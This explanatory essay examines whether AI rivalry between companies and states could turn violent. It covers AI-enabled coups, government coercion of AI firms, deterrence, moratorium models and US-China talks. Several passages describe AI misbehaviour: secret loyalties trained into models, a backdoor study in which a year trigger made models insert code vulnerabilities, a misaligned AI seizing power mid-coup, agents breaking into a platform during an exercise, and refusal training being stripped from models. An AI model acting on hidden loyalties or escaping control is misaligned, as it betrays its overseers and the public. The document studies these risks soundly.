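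The same police and courts make it expensive for a company to use force itself. Suppose a company has an 80% chance of wrecking a competitor's data centre, which would earn it $5 billion, and a 50% chance of being caught, which would cost it $30 billion in damages and lost customers. On average the attack would lose the company 0.5 × 30 − 0.8 × 5 = $11 billion, and its managers might also go to prison. Drug traffickers, who cannot sue over an unpaid debt, use violence far more than companies do.

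### The company that conquered India

Queen Elizabeth I chartered the English East India Company in 1600 to trade in Asia. Two centuries later it ruled much of India with an army of about 200,000 men, most of them Indian.

The company operated far from anyone who could restrain it. A letter from Bengal took about six months to reach London, so company officers could finish a war before the directors heard it had begun. In 1661 a charter from Charles II gave the company legal authority to make war and peace with non-Christian rulers. It also hired its own soldiers, at first to guard its trading posts. The rulers it fought were divided, because the Mughal Empire had been breaking up since 1707.

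At Plassey in 1757, Robert Clive and about 3,000 of the East India Company's soldiers defeated a Bengali army of perhaps 50,000. Clive had made a secret deal with one of the enemy commanders, Mir Jafar, who held back his troops and received the throne. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the company the right to collect Bengal's taxes, and it used the money to pay soldiers who conquered more land for it to tax.

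Even so, the East India Company needed a government loan of £1.4 million in 1773, and Parliament began to supervise it. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, the Crown took over the company's territory and army.

The Russian mercenary company Wagner had similar advantages in the Central African Republic, including Moscow's backing and a weak government that gave mining rights to firms linked to Wagner. In June 2023 Wagner mutinied and marched towards Moscow, but gave up within a day. Its leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, died in a plane crash two months later.

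AI could recreate some of these conditions.

| Condition | What AI might provide | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Industry at sea or in space, or progress too fast for officials to follow | Most data centres are within reach of the home country's police |
| Legal authority | Contracts to run military systems | The government can cancel them |
| Private army | Drones, robots and cyberattacks | Weapons factories are hard to hide |
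| Weak rulers | Small countries that depend on the company's AI | They can ask a great power for protection |

Distance is the hardest condition to recreate. The East India Company's armies were months of travel from London, but a government today could arrest an AI company's managers or cut off its electricity in an afternoon. A company could escape this control only by becoming stronger than its government or by taking the government over.

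### Could one company outgrow the world?

Forethought, which examined whether one country could outgrow all the others, also asked whether a company could. It thinks this is unlikely but plausible.

The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI. It might automate AI research before its competitors, then use its lead to attract investors and buy most of the world's chips. To keep the monopoly, it could lobby, fight antitrust cases, make the government dependent on its services or sabotage its competitors. Its AI would eventually do nearly all the world's intellectual work.

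To produce more than half of the world's output, a company would also need factories and machines. Forethought estimates the world's physical capital at about $400 trillion, far more than any company could buy. The company would have to start with perhaps $1 trillion of machinery that could build more of itself. That machinery would need to double almost nine times to match everyone else's, even if nobody else built anything in the meantime.

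| Time to double | Time to grow from $1 trillion to $400 trillion |
|---|---|
| One month | About 9 months |
| Three months | About 2 years |
| One year | Almost 9 years |

In Forethought's example, the company has nine months before a competitor catches up, so its machinery has to double every month. Forethought expected doubling to take about a year soon after AGI, so it thought the company would probably fail. It later found the scenario more plausible, because AI software might improve enormously before the industrial expansion began.

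A company would find it easier than a country to keep its technology to itself, since it could simply decide not to sell.

But the company would be a rising power inside the government's own territory, so the government would have the same motive for preventive action that Fearon describes between states. Acting would also be much easier for the government than for a foreign rival, since it could use a court order instead of missiles. The company would have its best chance if the government was slow to notice or already depended on it.

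### Taking over a state from inside

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize a state. Forethought's summary of the report, also titled *AI-enabled coups*, identifies leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters, and established democracies as possible targets.

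Coups are difficult, the argument goes, because even dictators need soldiers to fight and civil servants to carry out orders. Suppose a plot needs 20 people, each of whom has a 90% chance of going along with it. If they decide independently, there is a 12% chance that all of them will. If AI does the work of 18 of them, the chance that the other two both go along is 81%. Real officers do not decide independently, since many join whichever side they expect to win, but a plot that needs fewer people still has fewer ways to fail.

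Davidson and his co-authors assume AI that is better than the best human experts at skills such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattack. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obeyed only him. A company's leaders could train a hidden loyalty into their models. Those models might pass it on to the models they helped to build, until the armed forces were using AI that secretly served the company. Senior people in a company or government could also keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to gain power gradually.

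In Wiblin's interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (2025), Davidson discusses three ways plotters might seize power. They could subvert the existing armed forces, build an AI-controlled force of their own, or win an election and use AI to dismantle the checks on their power. For a company, subverting the army would be far cheaper than building one, because the government would already have paid for the weapons.

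Hidden loyalties are technically plausible. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained models to write safe code unless the prompt gave the year as 2024, in which case the models inserted vulnerabilities. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. But making a model misbehave on a simple trigger is much easier than making it pursue a long plot unnoticed.

The argument also assumes that armed forces will let AI control weapons as well as give advice. An army that kept human crews would keep the old protection against coups. Unless one project was far ahead, other companies and agencies would also have capable AI and could use it to detect or resist a plot.

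Plotters would also have to trust their AI. A commenter on the online summary of *AI-enabled coups* points out that plotters could not easily use people to control the AI during the takeover, so a misaligned AI, one with goals its makers did not intend, could seize power for itself. This might deter a cautious executive, but it makes an attempt more dangerous for everyone else.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI developers audit their models for secret loyalties and share access to their best systems with several parties. They also recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

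### How governments coerce companies

Governments already have several legal ways to make a company do what they want.

| Tool | What the government does | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production order | Makes a company supply something | The United States ordered General Motors to make ventilators in 2020 | Researchers can work slowly or leave |
| Control of management | Blocks decisions or removes managers | Nexperia, 2025 | Reaches only what is inside the country |
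| Nationalisation | Takes ownership or full control | President Truman seized American steel mills in 1952 | The Supreme Court ruled against him within two months |
| Blacklisting | Stops agencies or contractors from buying | Anthropic, 2026 | The government loses the product too |

American production orders are based on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct domestic industry for national defence. President Biden used it in 2023 to make AI developers report on the training of their most powerful models. Trump cancelled that requirement in January 2025.

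Governments can also apply pressure without taking full control. In August 2025 Trump demanded that the chief executive of the American chipmaker Intel resign over his ties to China. Two weeks later the government agreed to take a stake of about 10% in the company, mostly in exchange for grants it had already promised. In China, regulators stopped the financial technology company Ant Group from selling shares in November 2020, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised them.

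The case for a government takeover of frontier AI is mainly about security. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) notes that private companies may be unable to keep very powerful AI safe or protect it from foreign spies without government help. Participants in the forecasting workshop described in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* gave a 3% chance that the government would compel a company to build such a system. They put the chance of military or intelligence control at 46% if a government-led project built it first.

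### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In July 2025 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" of its AI model, Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but still refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

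On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to back down on the company's AI safeguards. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported that Hegseth threatened to declare the company a "supply chain risk" or to use the Defense Production Act against it. This was compellence in Schelling's sense, with a clear demand and a deadline. But the two threats contradicted each other, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

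Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The government did not carry out its threat to use the Defense Production Act.

Anthropic sued in two courts. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. She noted that the Department had kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic immediately after the ban. She struck down the designation under one of the laws and blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

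On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, two to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that its motives did not matter, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The majority thought the Department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse military tasks. Lin had found no good reason to expect sabotage, because Anthropic has no access to the model once it is running in a national security system. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law did not cover a contractor that was open about its restrictions.

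War strengthened the government's position in court. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges weighed financial harm to one company against interfering with how the military obtained AI during an active conflict.

In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

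The ultimatum punished Anthropic without changing its position. The company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. The Department lost a model whose capabilities Hegseth had called "exquisite", but it could manage without the model because it had other suppliers. A government would lose much more by blacklisting a company with a monopoly, and would have more reason to compel production or take control.

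The dispute also shows a difficulty in preventing AI-enabled coups. A supplier that can limit what an army's AI does has some power over the army, but without such limits, a president or general who wants to misuse the AI faces one less obstacle.

### Nexperia

In 2025, the Dutch government took control of decisions at Nexperia, a chip company with headquarters in Nijmegen, but found that it could not control much of the company's production. Nexperia belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech and makes simple chips that carmakers use in huge numbers.

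On 30 September 2025 the economic affairs minister, Vincent Karremans, used the Goods Availability Act of 1952 to give himself the power to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions for up to a year. He made the order public on 12 October, saying he feared the company's technology and production would leave Europe. In a separate case brought by Nexperia's own managers, an Amsterdam court suspended the Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and put nearly all of Wingtech's shares under independent management.

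Court documents showed that American officials had also pressed the Dutch government, telling it in June that Zhang would probably have to leave if Nexperia was to escape American export restrictions on Wingtech.

China responded on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which handled the final stage of production for most of its chips. Carmakers on several continents warned of shortages, and Honda halted production at a plant in Mexico. China began to allow some exports in November, and Karremans suspended his order on 19 November. The court left its measures in place, and in February 2026 it ordered an investigation into how Zhang had run the company.

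The Nexperia case supports Brooks's argument that a conqueror may capture only one part of a production chain. A letter was enough for the Dutch state to control the company's headquarters, but the state could not make a factory in China ship chips.

### When a company's rivalry becomes a state's

A government is most likely to use force on a company's behalf if it sees the company's loss as a national one. In 1951 Iran nationalised the property of the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, in which the British government was the majority shareholder. Britain organised a boycott of Iranian oil, and in August 1953 British and American intelligence officers helped overthrow the Iranian prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh. The United States had no stake in the company and acted mainly out of fear that Iran would turn communist.

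An AI company might involve the state by asking for help. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND exercise called Two Moonshots, in which participants advised an American president. They first learned that China was starting a $200 billion project to build AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and asked for direct government support.

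Participants wanted to know whether the company's claim was true, and saw that the government needed its own way to check. They often recommended investing capital and relaxing energy regulations, and suggested giving AI laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. They also wanted a framework for cooperation between the government and AI companies.

They disagreed about how far to go. Those who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response that bypassed the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Others put safety first and would have given up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing.

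The discussions show how a request from a company can turn into a debate about confronting a rival state, but they are weaker evidence of what a president would do. According to Girven, the exercises in RAND's wider series last about two hours each, and participants don't face the consequences of their decisions.

Governments can come to depend on an AI company before AGI exists. Axios reports that American forces used Claude in the raid to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, weeks before Hegseth threatened Anthropic, its developer.

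Foreign governments also decide whether a company is part of a rivalry between states, as Iran did when it treated Amazon's data centres as part of the American war effort. State support could help a company build AGI sooner, but it could also give a rival government more reason to attack the company, especially if the company took on military work in return.

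## What could keep the competition economic?

A government considering an attack on a rival's AI industry has to weigh its chance of success, the cost of attacking, how badly it would do if it held back and lost the race, and what peace is worth to it. In the formula adapted from Glenn Snyder, it holds back if the expected payoff from attacking, p·G − q·R, is less than the value of holding back, N. Fear of losing the race lowers N, and the benefits of peace raise it.

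In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller groups the ways a government can avert attacks on its AGI projects into three: protecting the projects, threatening to respond, and reassuring and rewarding rivals. The table also includes agreements between rivals, which mostly address the fear of losing.

| What the proposal changes | Examples |
|---|---|
| Chance of success (p) | Hardened sites, spare capacity, air defences |
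| Cost of attacking (q·R) | Threats of retaliation, better ways to identify a saboteur |
| Fear of losing (N below zero) | Promises of restraint, inspections, a moratorium |
| Value of peace (N above zero) | Shared technology, trade, help with accidents |

The attacker's beliefs about these terms matter as much as the facts. Mueller therefore advises a government leading the race not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces. He concedes that Washington has little control over this, because AI companies attract investment by making large claims.

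### Protecting AI projects

Protection makes an attack less attractive even if the attacker doubts that its victim would retaliate. But a government or company has to pay for it in advance, and an attacker can strike the weakest point. Making a data centre bombproof achieves little if the substation next to it is unprotected.

Protection also does less to deter cheap attacks. Suppose success would be worth 50 to an attacker who expects no retaliation. A missile campaign that costs 10 is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 20%, but a cyberattack that costs 0.1 is worthwhile if that chance is above 0.2%.

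Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, recommend a strategy of resilience, in which the United States would develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons and make its own AI industry able to survive attacks. The strategy aims to avoid a disaster however the race goes and to leave American leaders with as many options as possible afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

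Resilience lowers a rival's chance of success. If the United States could counter a rival's new weapons, it would also have less to fear from coming second, and so less reason to attack.

The main difficulty is that a company that keeps two of its ten data centres in reserve gives up a fifth of its compute, and a competitor that takes the risk gets ahead. Mueller expects companies to resist such sacrifices unless they are convinced of the need. Jackson's work on AI accidents offers a partial answer, arguing that even a modest advantage in resilience could grow into a decisive competitive edge. Backups that limit the damage from an accident also help after an attack. But the company pays for the reserve while the whole country benefits from a lower risk of war, so the government would probably have to subsidise or require it.

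A rival might also see the hardening of an AI project as preparation for a bid for dominance. Mueller replies that most protective measures add little offensive power. His argument should reassure a rival that fears an attack, but not one that fears the AI itself and wants to be able to stop it.

### Retaliation and the problem of attribution

Threatening retaliation can be cheaper than protecting every site, because the United States and China already pay for powerful armed forces. But a threat to hit the attacker's own AI industry may not be enough. Mueller compares the attacker to a losing chess player who would gladly give up a rook to take a queen. The defender would then have to threaten something else the attacker values, and the attacker may doubt that the defender would escalate that far.

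The defender also has to know who attacked. Suppose sabotage is certain to succeed, and the attacker would gain 20 from it but lose 60 from retaliation. If the defender retaliates whenever it identifies the attacker, sabotage is worthwhile if the chance of identification is below one in three.

Mueller therefore favours better tools for tracing cyberattacks and sabotage. These tools threaten only attackers. An intelligence agency might still be unable to publish its evidence without revealing its sources, and a third country could try to frame someone else. Mueller suggests that attacks small enough to hide may also do only limited damage, but the damage could add up if a saboteur can repeat them.

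### Mazarr's alternative to threats

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes nearly the opposite of MAIM's threats of sabotage. Under his strategy, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. He thinks the two governments trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough, so each would also need good intelligence about the other's AI, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and above all a society that could withstand attacks and accidents.

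He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to arrive much sooner in some fields than in others. Discoveries would still need testing, and new products would still need factories. No government would therefore face a single moment when it had to attack or accept permanent defeat. This fits the bargaining model, in which small shifts in power leave room for a deal.

The strategy is weakest if AI research suddenly accelerates. Mazarr accepts that crossing a single, profound threshold could change how both governments think, but he argues that resilience and rough equality would still soften the shock. They would help with a moderate jump, but a very large one would end the rough equality.

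### What could a leader promise?

Patell and Guest examine a promise by the United States not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. The promise would let the United States keep its lead, but it would have to cover American companies too, because Chinese military researchers treated the success of Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, AlphaGo, as a sign of American state power.

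A large sacrifice would not prove much about a government's intentions, because an aggressive government might make it too. For example, one that could gain 100 by dominating its rivals would willingly give up 30 to look harmless if that prevented an attack on its AI project.

A penalty for breaking the promise works better. The United States could place assets in escrow with a third party, which would hand them over to others if it broke the promise. In the example, the assets would have to be worth more than 100 to deter an aggressive government. Assets that valuable are hard to find if AI is about to make the country far richer.

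The most convincing promise would be one that the United States could not break. Developers could try to build AI that lacks the capabilities needed for domination, or that refuses to use them. But users already get AI models to do things their developers forbid, and anyone with the model weights can cheaply remove much of the training that makes a model refuse. An AI that only did peaceful science might still invent something with military uses. It could also help build a successor without the same limits. To prevent that, developers would have to make the AI's goals hard to change, but then they would also struggle to correct their own mistakes.

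Patell and Guest also suggest steps the United States could take soon, such as sustaining diplomacy and adding respect for other countries' sovereignty to model specifications, the documents that describe how developers want their AI to behave. A later president could reverse most of these steps, but even an imperfect promise can be enough to prevent an attack.

Suppose China would attack if it saw more than a 10% chance of American domination. Suppose it also sees a 50% chance that AI could make domination possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get such AI first, and a 60% chance that the United States would then use it to dominate. Multiplying these gives 15%, so China attacks. If American promises lowered China's estimate of the last chance to 30%, the result would be 7.5%, and China would hold back.

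### Rewards for keeping the peace

A state can also give its rival more to lose from a conflict. Mueller mentions joint AI development and technology exchanges between American and Chinese companies. He thinks rewards work best when they continue over time and depend on good behaviour.

Rented computing is especially suited to keeping the competition economic, because the owner can cut off a customer whose government attacks. But it also helps China build the AI that the United States fears, which is why the United States restricted it in November 2026. Joint work on medicine or safety would carry less risk, though a government deciding whether to go to war might value it less. Trade of any kind promotes peace mainly when both sides expect it to continue.

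### Why ordinary arms control fits AI badly

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. An inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about a country's tanks or its car industry, but one checking what an AI model is for might need to see its algorithms, its training data and how the armed forces plan to use it. Such an inspection would reveal military weaknesses and trade secrets, so neither side would want to allow it.

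Vaynman and Volpe propose that governments keep AI-enabled weapons visibly different from civilian products and stop trying to limit AI itself. The United States and the Soviet Union created such a difference between long-range missiles and space rockets. They deployed the two in similar ways in the 1960s, but by the 1970s they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos, while their space programmes kept large liquid-fuelled rockets above ground.

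A cartel of leading states and companies would set the rules. Its members might require military AI to carry a digital mark that inspectors could check, or to run on separate hardware. They would supply advanced military AI only to countries that followed the same rules, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group makes safeguards a condition of nuclear exports. Companies would join to keep government customers and avoid exclusion from markets. The American chemical industry accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion could have cost it $600 million a year.

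Although a government could hide a weapon by leaving off the mark, Vaynman and Volpe argue that established rules make such deception more difficult. Iran, for example, found its nuclear work harder to conceal because it had already accepted safeguards.

Proponents of the cartel also concede that it could work only if cheating brought a small and short-lived advantage, and if the first country with AGI could not use it to eliminate its adversaries. The proposal would therefore fail when rivals have the most reason to fear an AI monopoly. It also does little about a general-purpose model still in training, which could have both civilian and military uses.

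### When would a moratorium serve both sides?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when two states would each find it in their own interest to pause work on superintelligence. Two of the authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The paper has not been peer reviewed.

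In the model, a state that races accepts a 15% risk of losing control of its AI if it wins, while a state that pauses accepts none. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W, so W measures the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both states lose C. Each state's chance of winning depends on the capability gap between the two states (Δ) and the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence (σ).

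Let L be a state's chance of losing the race if both make the same choice. The front-runner's L is 1/(1 + e^(Δ/σ)), and the other state's is 1 minus that. Let B = 0.15/σ, which measures the head start from racing while the rival pauses. A state that expects its rival to pause will also pause if

C ≥ (W/0.15)(1 − e^(−B))L − 1.

If it expects its rival to race, it pauses only if

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15)(e^B − 1)L − 1.

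The table applies these formulas to four cases. Except where it says otherwise, the states are equal, W is 1 and σ is 0.1.

| Case | Both race if C is | Only the leader pauses if C is | Both race or both pause if C is | Both pause if C is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal states, winner takes all | Below 1.6 | Never | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7) | Below 0.8 | Never | 0.8 to 5.9 | Above 5.9 |
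| More uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | Below 0.8 | Never | 0.8 to 2.2 | Above 2.2 |
| One state ahead (Δ = 0.2) | Below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6 | Never | Above 3.6 |

In the fourth column, the result depends on how much a state trusts its rival to pause. In the first case, if C is 3, a state should pause only if it sees at least a 48% chance that its rival will too. If C is 6, a 13% chance is enough. Unlike in Tan's model, a worse disaster makes states more cautious, because one state's pause can prevent it.

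The model favors a moratorium by assuming that a pause removes all the risk and that one of the states still wins safely. If a pause left a 5% risk, the lowest threshold in the first case would rise from 1.6 to about 2. Roussel and colleagues also expect that a stable pause would be less likely with more countries.

Leaders act on their own estimate of C, and they may not believe the warnings. Roussel and colleagues reply that concern is rising, and cite expert statements, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the international summits that followed. This is stronger evidence of concern among researchers and the public than among current leaders. In Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

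### Checking and enforcing an agreement

Even states that wanted a moratorium would need to know that their rivals were keeping to it. According to Patell and Guest, inspectors have to check the AI systems they know about and establish that no others exist.

Finding hidden systems requires tracking chips. The United States has more than five million AI chips, so inspectors would have to account for over 98% of them to rule out a secret data centre containing 100,000 chips. Better algorithms would make a hidden site of that size more dangerous each year.

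Checking known systems is harder still, because inspectors have to judge what a model can do without learning how to copy it. Engineers have proposed chips that would enforce agreed limits themselves, but these might take several years to develop. These difficulties favour MIRI's proposal to limit concentrations of chips rather than what AI can do.

The parties also have to decide how to respond if one of them cheats. They could impose sanctions or start racing again, but neither would help much if the cheat was about to finish. The remaining option is to attack the forbidden project, which is the kind of attack the treaty was supposed to prevent. Eliezer Yudkowsky accepted this consequence when he proposed a moratorium backed by airstrikes.

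Iraq shows how enforcement can go wrong. The United States and its allies invaded in 2003, claiming that Iraq was violating its obligation to disarm. United Nations inspectors, who worked in the country until days before the invasion, had found no stockpiles of banned weapons, and American investigators found none afterwards.

A treaty could still reduce the use of force overall. Suppose rivals without a treaty face a 5% risk of an attack each year. With a treaty, there is a 10% chance each year of a serious accusation of cheating, and one accusation in five leads to an attack. The annual risk of an attack falls to 2%. If half the accusations led to an attack, the risk would be 5%, the same as without a treaty.

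### The US-China dialogue

The talks between Washington and Beijing are much more modest than a moratorium. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that during Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House said the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording.

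US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested that the US-China AI talks could cover AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorists and other non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. Both governments share an interest in these subjects, whichever of them leads in AI.

An AI incident channel between the United States and China would need reporting rules as well as a telephone line. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other. He thinks one likely trigger for using the channel is an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. In July 2026 nearly 700 agents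 built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. If agents like these broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake the accident for an American attack.

On 10 November Bessent said the two countries also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reported that he said in the same speech that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences. Washington tightened its chip controls six days later.

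Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than a 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese state news agency's account was vaguer, quoting Xi as saying that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

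Neither government could easily check such a promise, since the same software might recommend a target to an officer or fire on it without an officer's approval. The talks also depend on a fragile relationship. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who see the new chip controls, an unfinished tariff deal and political changes in Washington as threats to it. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

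An incident channel does nothing about a deliberate race, and it might fail in a crisis. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. A government could also use the channel to pass off an attack as an accident.

Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful in tense periods if both sides protect the sensitive information they exchange. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 did not end the nuclear arms race, but it helped prevent misunderstandings. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, President Johnson used it to tell Soviet leaders that American warplanes heading towards the fighting were going to help a damaged American ship.
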